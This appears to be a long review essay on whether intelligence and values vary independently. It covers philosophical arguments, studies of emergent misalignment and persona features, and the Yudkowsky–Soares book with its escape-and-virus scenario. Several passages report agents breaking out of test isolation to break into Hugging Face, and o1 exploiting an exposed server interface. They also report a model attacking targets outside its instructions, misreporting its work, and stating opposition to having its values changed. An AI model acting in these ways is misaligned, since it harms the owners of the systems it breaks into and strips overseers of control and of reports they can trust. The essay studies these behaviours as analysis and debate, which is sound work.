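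### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström says that three contested claims must all be true for morality to restrain a superintelligence. Moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If each claim independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%.

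Philosophers have argued about the third claim for centuries. Internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive not to do it. If a man says that cruelty is wrong but feels no reluctance to be cruel, we suspect he doesn't mean what he says. The British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean only what other people call wrong. Externalists think a person can know that cruelty is wrong and not care. On their view, caring is separate from knowing, and most people care because of their upbringing and sympathies.

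Internalism does little to help the moral realist. Consider a machine that can predict every moral opinion a person would express but isn't moved by any of them. An externalist can say that the machine knows right from wrong but lacks the motive to act on it, while an internalist has to say that it has never made a moral judgement and has only learned what humans call wrong. A realist who accepts internalism must then explain why more intelligence would turn that knowledge into real moral judgement. Häggström imagines telling a Go program that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, and the program could agree but carry on because its goals concern Go.

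Many internalists make a weaker claim, that moral judgements move people insofar as they are rational. This allows that depressed or weak-willed people may not be moved by their moral judgements. The blogger uses the claim to explain intelligent psychopaths, who on this view are not fully rational. But the weaker claim helps only if a superintelligence would be rational in this demanding sense, not just very good at getting what it wants.

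A real motive can also lose to a stronger one. In a survey published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60% of American ethics professors thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, a rate not clearly different from that of the other professors. Expert moral reasoning seems to have changed the ethicists' opinions much more than what they ate. A superintelligence might have a stronger will, but it could equally use that will to pursue a bad goal.

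Even if the Tall Order held, acting morally might be bad for us. Bostrom considered the possibility that maximising pleasure is what's morally right. A superintelligence that did this would convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever substance produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested letting it have almost all of the accessible universe while keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. But the blogger says that if killing us were objectively good, we shouldn't try to prevent it.

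Suppose someone thinks AI poses a 10% risk to humanity if the Tall Order fails and none if it holds. If it has a 12.5% chance of holding, the overall risk is 8.75%. People would need to be much more confident that moral realism is true, and that moral truths would motivate an AI, before they could rely on it instead of other precautions.

### Minds that evolved and machines that didn't

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, looks for the link between intelligence and values in biology. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to the need of living things to keep themselves going. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison that might otherwise have killed it. Its sense of taste does in advance what natural selection would have done later. Over time, organisms acquired a great many such mechanisms,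 and Heylighen thinks that perception and reasoning evolved alongside them to serve the same ends. He applies this to language models as follows:

1. No mind can examine all the possible consequences of its actions.
2. An intelligent mind therefore needs values to direct its attention to what matters.
3. Organisms acquired such values through evolution, and language models absorb them from human writing.
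4. So a language model's intelligence comes with broadly human values, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and Dreyfus had relied on it too. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen infers that a machine that judged every step by its effect on paperclip production would have too many possibilities to work through. It could never even list all the obstacles, which would include termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

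Chess also shows where the argument goes wrong. Stockfish can't examine all those games either, yet it beats every human with the help of rough measures of what matters for winning. A paperclip machine would need similar measures of what matters for making paperclips, but it wouldn't have to list every obstacle. Health workers eradicated smallpox without such a list. These measures are values in Heylighen's broad sense, but they needn't be moral, just as a safe-breaker's sense of what matters for opening safes needn't be.

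The third premise is more interesting because it concerns systems that exist. Heylighen says that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory will never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He is probably right about the factory, but people have written a great deal about revenge, fraud and conquest, and he says himself that history is full of wars, coups and poisonings. A model that absorbs values from human writing could absorb rivalry and the fear of death along with kindness. Heylighen admits that a model might try to save its user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, and relies on further training to prevent this. The break-in at Hugging Face a month before his paper suggests that such training doesn't yet prevent every harmful step.

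Heylighen also argues that AI has only "acquired preferences", with no inborn drive to survive or to dominate. If the power failed, a language model would do nothing to restore it. Pinker had argued much the same, and the reply to both is that a machine's task can give it a reason to stay on. Heylighen also says that acquired preferences lack the bodily basis that makes biological values persist. If so, a model's acquired decency may not persist when it conflicts with the model's task, which is another problem for his optimism.

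Evolution gave our ancestors parental love and sympathy as well as rivalry. A machine that never evolved would start without any of these, so its lack of an evolutionary past is no more reason to expect kindness than cruelty. Heylighen's biological argument makes it plausible that the way a mind came about shapes what it values. To work out what a trained machine values, we would therefore look at what its training rewarded.

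### Neither independent nor bound to converge

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, proposed that greater intelligence tends to change a mind's values without leading every mind to the same ones. Taylor calls this relation between intelligence and goals "oblique". It falls between the "orthogonal" view, that a mind's values needn't change as it becomes more intelligent, and the "diagonal" view, that all minds end up with the same values.

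One of her reasons is that simple minds often have inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader could keep selling it swaps until its money ran out. A more intelligent agent would notice and change at least one preference. Learning can also change the concepts a mind uses to express its goals, as Gillis had argued. Someone who cares about the fate of souls but comes to believe that everything is made of particles has to decide what, if anything, that concern was about.

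Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and values having an umbrella in the rain at 2, while another thinks the chance is 25% and values it at 4. Both expect a benefit of 1 from carrying an umbrella, so they will make the same choice, and an observer can't tell who thinks rain is more likely and who cares more about having an umbrella when it rains. Unlike the paperclip planner, a trained network or a human brain may mix beliefs and values so thoroughly that improving one changes the other.

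Defenders of the weak version of the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only possible minds, can accept nearly all of this. The changes Taylor describes also have no particular tendency towards kindness, since the agent with the inconsistent preferences can become consistent by changing any one of them. She says herself that superintelligences need not be morally good. She also thinks human values could not survive unchanged in a superintelligence, even if its designers did their best to preserve them, because those values too would shift as it learned.

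Nobody knows how large these shifts would be. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees from full convergence, though she admits it is unclear what this number measures. Aaronson's large angle is no easier to check. *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests a more practical approach, which is to consider the resources needed to build a fully general system. A system can save computation by specialising in recurring patterns, so completely separating its abilities from its goals is possible in principle but extremely inefficient. Real designs would then fall somewhere between full generality and narrow specialisation, and engineers could study where.

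Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström describes the middle ground by picturing a self-revising machine's goal as a point that moves until it settles. It can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and in only one place if the Tall Order is true. In between, there might be a limited number of places where it can settle, and its starting point would determine which one it reaches. Designers would not have to get the initial goal exactly right, but they would have to know which final goals people could accept and choose a starting point that leads to one of them.

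## What trained models show about capability and goals, 2023–2026

Philosophers argued largely without experiments about whether capability and goals can vary independently. Researchers can now test this on language models by retraining a model, or altering its internal workings, and measuring the effect on its skill and its values. "Values" here means only the outcomes that a model's answers and actions favour.

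If capability and goals are separable, training should be able to change a model's values without changing its capability. If moral convergence is right, models should behave better as they become more capable. An intermediate view is that values are linked, so training that changes one will also shift some of the others.

Experiments on trained models can test the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, which is about what training readily produces, but not the weak version, which is about what minds are possible. Even for the practical version, the available models are an unusual sample, because none is a superintelligence and all learned from human writing. A far more capable system might revise its values in ways these models can't. A system that learned mostly by trial and error might never pick up the human values these models start with.

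### Ethics scores and conduct

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests that companies present as measures of safety really measure capability. They reduced the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge to one capability score per model, much as other researchers do when they look for a general factor. They then calculated how closely the results of each safety test correlated with that score.

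Scores on ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, about as close as that between people's SAT and ACT mathematics scores. More capable models tended to do worse on two tests of conduct. In MACHIAVELLI, a model plays text adventure games in which it can get ahead by doing harm, and good behaviour had a correlation of −0.50 with capability. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user prefers, had a correlation of −0.67 with capability.

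The more capable models knew more about ethics but behaved somewhat worse on the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation between capability and sycophancy in base models, which have been through pretraining only, so fine-tuning on the ratings of people who like to hear that they are right probably isn't the whole explanation. The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker than it looks, because scores differed little from one model to the next. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across a few dozen of them can't show that capability caused the bad conduct.

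Still, the result counts against citing a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence of good values. A believer in moral convergence can reply that these models know only what people call wrong and have never made a moral judgement of their own. But someone who makes that reply can no longer cite rising ethics scores as support for convergence.

### Bad code and worse advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a surprising result by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers: the model told users to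 electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

In an important control, the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class, and training on the same flawed code did not have this effect. The model apparently generalized from the kind of assistant that would slip a flaw into someone's program without telling them, rather than from the code itself.

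Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but those trained on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests was affected about as much, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

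Reinforcement learning produced it too. This method gives a model a single score per attempt instead of thousands of words to imitate. The team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and some of the resulting models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. Their method went roughly like this:

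1. They recorded the activity of about 2.1 million features on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They strengthened each of these artificially in the original model and checked whether it began to misbehave.
4. They kept the ten that had the strongest effect, and confirmed that weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.

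The strongest of the ten responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm. The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining because the text it predicts comes from many kinds of people. When developers later reward bad advice, training can easily raise the score by strengthening a character who gives bad advice, which also strengthens that character's other habits.

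### Whether the skill survives

A model that gives terrible answers may simply be broken, so its misbehaviour supports separability only if its skill remains. Early studies often didn't check this carefully. Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark, EMERGE, partly to do so. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of thirteen harmful datasets, producing 104 altered models, and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside its training. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers, and these controls barely changed.

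The shift is the change in a model's rate of misbehavior divided by the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaves in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Capability is the average score on three tests, covering science questions, school mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Shift in misbehaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
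|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Four of the models shifted by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 while their capability scores moved by less than two points either way. That is close to what separability predicts, but those four also gave noticeably more confused or rambling answers (last column). EMERGE leaves such answers out when it counts misbehaviour, so the shift isn't just confusion, but the training didn't change values alone.

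A model's size made no clear difference to how easily fine-tuning corrupted it, which fits poorly with the expectation that more capable models will hold on to good values, though the two newest models did resist best. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but this may be weak evidence about its values. The fine-tuning method adds small adjustable parts to a network, and because of this model's unusual design, they reached its attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B, the other new model, looks fine on average but shifted by 0.425 on deception.

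All these figures come from one training run per combination, with two other language models as judges, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Bundles

Heylighen's view that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge is a fairly good description of their default behaviour. But training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of bad code was enough to make it favour answers that almost everyone finds abhorrent, while it still wrote fluent English. A modest amount of further training can therefore change a model's values without removing its knowledge.

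The values are partly linked, which makes them harder to separate from one another. Training models on insecure code also made them distinctly more discriminatory, even though they scored zero, on average, on the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. But EMERGE shows that misaligned models don't all misbehave in the same way, so the values aren't a single quantity. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of altered models with identical scores on the eight questions, and in 68% of these pairs the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

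Attempts to repair misaligned models show the same partial connection. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after it was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that corresponds to honesty. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46% to between 75% and 79%, above the 56% scored by the model before fine-tuning. The same change also lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but only to between 21% and 24%.

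Something similar appears in models' internal activity. Researchers can represent concepts as directions in that activity, and the angle between two directions indicates how closely the concepts are related in the model. Unrelated concepts are at about 90 degrees. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) measured six kinds of moral concern, such as respect for authority, and found average angles of about 75 degrees. The six are distinct but share a common component. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) looked for the parts of several models that handle particular values. For most pairs of values, these parts overlapped little, but in one small model those for harmlessness and honesty overlapped considerably. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used sentences that vary separately in how grammatical they are, how moral their content is and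 how valuable it is, and found that some models mix up moral goodness with other kinds of goodness.

These measurements show how models represent moral ideas, but a model could represent an idea perfectly without acting on it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests separability more directly. It examines whether a model's tendency to be a bad assistant can be removed while keeping its ability to write a convincing villain, which is useful for helping novelists. The researchers found one set of directions for the tendency and another for the skill, and the two sets looked almost completely separate geometrically. But removing the first set reduced the model's ability to portray villains at least as much as it reduced its misbehaviour.

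This is a problem for the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, at least in its crudest form, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. If a model relies on the same mechanisms to understand bad people and to act like one, developers can't make it safe just by removing its ability to act badly, unless they also remove that understanding.

### Where the villains come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something like a wish to dominate in the machines themselves, which bears on the projection charge, though neither side had quite predicted the form it took. They searched four open models for features like OpenAI's toxic persona. Strengthening a single feature in one model, Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Most of the features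 that produced misaligned answers concerned gaining power and control, and viewing ethical limits as obstacles. When one of them was strengthened, a model wrote "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

The team then searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most. They found fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, dark role-play and a lot of mockery. People shaped by natural selection wrote the web, and a network can learn from their writing to play a tyrant, even though it has no hormones and, as Pinker, Zador and LeCun rightly said, never went through natural selection itself.

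The search doesn't prove that those pages created the features, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models were trained on. When the researchers fine-tuned models directly on the human-written pages, the models became incoherent rather than malicious. Fine-tuning on exchanges that another language model had written on the same themes raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to about 10%, compared with 4% for exchanges based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly links the villain character to the assistant role, rather than teaching the model that character. This fits a finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) that a model's internal activity before harmful training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterward.

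None of this supports instrumental convergence, because a model that talks like a film villain hasn't inferred that power would help it achieve its goal. If anything, the evidence partly supports the critics, since the domination is human in origin, though the risk doesn't depend on where a model learned it.

### Putting it right again

The same ease of change also helps people who want to make models safe. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in about the same time. Vetter and colleagues reduced one model's rate from 27.5% to about 1% without retraining, by strengthening a feature associated with polite expressions of uncertainty.

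These results are encouraging, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine would defend its goals against all correction. They are also about as strong evidence that capability and goals are separable as the original damage was. If someone can improve a model's values with 120 examples, someone else can damage them with as little training.

Wang and colleagues do not claim that light retraining would fix every kind of misbehaviour. On a wider set of tests, some kinds had not returned to their original level by the end of the retraining. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can also hide the problem, so that a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when something in the conversation resembles its harmful training. The toxic persona feature may help reveal misalignment before it appears in a model's answers. In one experiment, the feature became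 more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test.

### Do preferences become more coherent?

The risk argument is mostly about goals rather than bad characters. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether models have anything like a consistent set of goals. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which one each model would prefer, and repeated each question with the order reversed.

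The researchers used the model's answers to estimate an average value for each outcome and the variance around it. If outcome *x* has an average of 1 and *y* an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the method predicts that the model will choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better these predictions match the model's choices, the more those choices resemble those of an agent with a single scale of values.

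Utility functions fitted the preferences of more capable models better. Someone who chose between each pair of three outcomes by tossing a coin would have circular preferences, like those in Taylor's example of tea, coffee and juice, a quarter of the time. The largest models had them less than 1% of the time. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of what it might yield, as decision theory recommends. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest a little over 60% of the time.

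Some of these preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It might well deny these preferences if asked directly. The more capable models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, which is not what one would expect from a simple version of instrumental convergence. But they were also more opposed to having their own values changed, and preserving one's values is one of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this opposition was a stated preference, and that they didn't see models resisting anyone.

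Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, a result that a believer in moral convergence might welcome. They attribute the similarity to the models being trained on much the same text. Testing that explanation against the idea that understanding leads every mind to the same values would require equally capable models trained on very different writing. The models also converged on some values that hardly anyone would call moral. The team then retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. This reduced its political bias, including on questions that weren't in the training, so even fairly coherent values could be replaced.

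A one-letter answer to a hypothetical question may be weak evidence of a goal, since a person can have consistent opinions on which painting to save without ever making an effort to see or protect one.

### Do failures become less coherent?

The risk argument depends on systems that pursue a goal through a long series of actions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for this by asking how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. Suppose one archer always hits 10 centimetres to the left of the target, while another hits 10 centimetres to the left half the time and 10 to the right the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first archer's error is all bias, a steady deviation, and the second's is all variance. A machine that competently pursued the wrong goal would be like the first archer. They define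 incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first archer scores 0 and the second scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, which is some evidence against a settled wish to survive.

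Greater capability had a mixed effect on the consistency of models' errors. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their ability to identify that point improved faster than their ability to stay on the path towards it.

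Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a bad goal. That would favour people like Rao, who regards the danger as ordinary engineering risk. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as bias and variance both fall. If a small model has a bias component of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger one has 5 and 15, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

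Hägele and colleagues raise the more important limit themselves. Their tasks have right answers, and the models had been trained to give them. If developers instead reward the wrong thing, which was Russell's worry, Hägele and colleagues expect steady bias to dominate as models improve. Random errors also matter less over many attempts. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to a sixteenth. Irreversible actions can't be averaged, but a group of agents that can retry and compare results may get some of the same benefit.

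The two studies don't really contradict each other, because one measured which outcomes a model picks when forced to choose and the other measured how reliably it reaches a goal. A person can likewise know what they want but be very bad at pursuing it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a common goal. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with more than 1,000 agents, each with a separate problem to solve. After the agents bypassed their isolation and reached the internet, many joined the break-in. METR, which investigated, judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

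This evidence partly supports both sides of the dispute over projection. The critics expected no lust for power, and METR didn't find one. The agents' interest in the scoring is very different from the motives of Pinker's alpha male. The defenders had always said that no such lust was necessary, and here a group of agents acquired access they weren't supposed to have because it was useful for a dull task. This is a modest example of instrumental convergence, since the agents sought information and access for the job at hand and there is no sign that they wanted to keep either.

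The incident is more damaging for moral convergence, but only if the agents understood that they were doing something wrong, which the outcome alone doesn't show. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute help with this question. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have suspected that the exercise wasn't real. Even so, a model that was about the most capable in the world at the time sometimes knowingly went beyond its instructions.

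The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has badly misunderstood the Hugging Face incident. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its safety controls for the test, as a car maker might cut a brake line to see what happens. He said the thousand agents were one program running many times, and that they didn't break out of the test environment, because it had failed. He blames the company for incompetence and negligence, and says talk of scheming agents distracts from this. He accepts that AI products can do serious damage, like a toy that a child might choke on. But he ranks the risk of AI wiping out humanity with the possibility that "aliens might land tomorrow", and thinks people believe in it mainly because of science fiction.

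Kaplan is right that a badly built test is the company's fault, and that an intrusion people detected and stopped is not evidence that AI will kill everyone. His other points are weaker than he thinks. Copies of one program share the same skills and habits, which probably makes it easier for them to work together. Even if access was left open, it still matters that the agents used it to enter somebody else's systems. And switching off the controls makes the incident a better test of moral convergence, because under that theory a mind with enough understanding wouldn't need them.

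The comparison with aliens also leaves out that several companies are trying to build more capable agents. Mounk mentioned the suggestion that models trained on science fiction about AI taking over may pick up ideas from it. If so, these stories would contribute to the risk itself as well as to people's fear of it.

### A better model that behaved worse

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The new model was better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the job was done, which the company calls laziness, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it was also more likely to carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that was unsafe, and less reliable when it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did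 worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the report of her remarks didn't identify them.

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want a well-behaved product, but when it made its model more capable, the model behaved worse. This counts against the view that conduct improves with skill, though it is only one case and outsiders can't check the tests. OpenAI also noticed the problem and acted on it before release, as LeCun said people would.

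It isn't a clean example of separability either. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain describes safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. This is plausible because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are there because somebody wanted it to stop. If training rewards persistence in general, the skill and the disobedience may be largely the same habit. Developers would then have to teach the model to distinguish deliberate restrictions from accidental obstacles, and reward it for stopping when it meets a restriction.

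## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the quarrel that followed, 2025–2026

A year before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that training a machine to finish difficult tasks also trains it to get past obstacles. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and, according to Singal, became a bestseller. They mean the title literally, and claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5% and Soares at above 95%. Soares objects even to the word "risk", arguing that people in a car speeding towards a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk".

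### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans came to dominate other animals because people can predict and steer in so many areas. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but people can build dams, hives and rockets. A superintelligence, as they define it, would beat every human at nearly all prediction and steering problems where there is room for improvement. That last condition excludes games like noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly. The definition doesn't need a single number for intelligence, so most of Kelly's objections to a single scale don't apply to it.

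Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers reward a network for solving hard problems, without choosing how it solves them.
2. Hard problems contain obstacles. Habits of thought that keep looking for a way round them succeed more often, so training strengthens those habits, and the machine comes to behave as though it wants things.
3. What it ends up wanting is only loosely related to what the developers rewarded.
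4. Hardly anything it might want would be best served by a world full of healthy, free people.
5. A superintelligence could get its way against human resistance. It would kill people as a side effect of using the planet's resources, or to stop them from building a rival.
6. Developers can't learn from a failure that kills everyone, so their methods have to work the first time.

The evidence for the second step includes an accident in 2024, when OpenAI tested its model o1 on computer security puzzles. Each required breaking into a server and retrieving a secret piece of text. One server had failed to start, which should have made its puzzle impossible. The model scanned the network and found that the testers had left open an interface for controlling the servers. It used this to start a fresh copy of the broken server with an instruction to print the secret. Nobody had trained o1 specifically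 to do that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later behaved similarly on a larger scale. This is good evidence that training on hard tasks produces persistence, but weaker evidence of a lasting want, since o1 had no further aim once it had the text.

For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the taste for sugar that evolution gave people, which later led to the invention of sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Nobody watching early humans could have predicted this from what natural selection rewarded. Similarly, a machine trained to please its users might prefer artificial conversation partners that are easier to please than people.

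The analogy leaves out that developers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it, whereas natural selection never examined anybody's preferences. The sixth step is partly an answer to this, because developers test the machine while it is too weak to take over, and the results have to hold once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers test everything they can on the ground, and probes still fail in space, where nobody can reach them. But some probes work, including both Viking landers that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s, so the comparison is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that failure is nearly certain.

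Many readers doubt the fourth step because a superintelligence would give up so little by sparing us. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky answered this objection in a 2024 essay with the example of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, and he won't give you $77 just because he can easily afford it. This refutes the idea that a machine would spare people simply because it has vast resources. But many rich people do give small sums to causes they care about slightly, so the example doesn't show that a machine with even a little concern for people would refuse. Whether training produces such concern is again a question for the third step.

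The middle of the book is a story about a machine called Sable, which escapes from the company that trained it and engineers a virus that causes cancer. People then depend on AI to find treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as only one way events could go. They call for a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and think governments must be willing to bomb data centres that break the rules.

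The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence probably could kill us, and finds Yudkowsky and Soares strongest on that point. The reviewer was less satisfied with several premises they leave implicit, such as that the warning signs have already appeared, so any plan worth carrying out is worth carrying out now. The reviewer couldn't call these premises fatally flawed, but wished the two had stated and defended them.

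### A worldview or an argument

Another criticism of the book was that it promotes a worldview instead of making an argument. A worldview here means a combination of basic assumptions, evidence, habits of interpreting that evidence, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts support one another, so a faulty one is hard to notice. People who expect AI to be a normal technology, as important as electricity but no more likely to wipe us out, have a worldview too. A person can switch between the two but cannot see things both ways at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit.

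The charge describes fairly well how the two sides treat the same facts. Some chatbots have flattered users into believing they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The flattery continued after companies tried to reduce it, even though ChatGPT, when asked, will say that a chatbot shouldn't do this. The evidence fits both Yudkowsky and Soares's view, that the machine has a preference nobody intended and knows better, and the view of someone in the other camp, that this is a faulty product its maker hasn't finished repairing.

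But the six steps are an argument, even if they belong to a worldview. A reader can accept the second step and reject the third without changing her outlook on everything else. Values also play a smaller part than the charge suggests. Yudkowsky thinks a well-designed superintelligence is the only way humanity will colonise other galaxies, but a person who finds that hope absurd can still ask whether a badly designed one would kill us.

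The charge is strongest against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. If each of the six steps has a 95% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. To reach 99.5%, each step would need a probability of roughly 99.9%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this calculation because their confidence comes from a general picture in which almost every path ends badly. The evidence about o1 and sucralose illustrates that picture but is much too weak to justify 99.5% confidence in it.

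### Whether anything could count against the book

In November 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, published a reply to people who say the company's work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They focus on Yudkowsky and Soares's book and its claim that AI systems will have alien preferences. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that critics should look for the best form of an argument across several texts, while others asked where that better form could be found.

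A claim is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. Suppose someone gives the book's theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a present-day model would pass a certain safety test 90% of the time if the theory is true and 99% of the time if it isn't. One pass lowers the theory's probability to about 48%, and ten independent passes lower it to 28%. But if a defender says models too weak to take over will behave well whether or not the theory is true, even a thousand passes by such models can't count against it.

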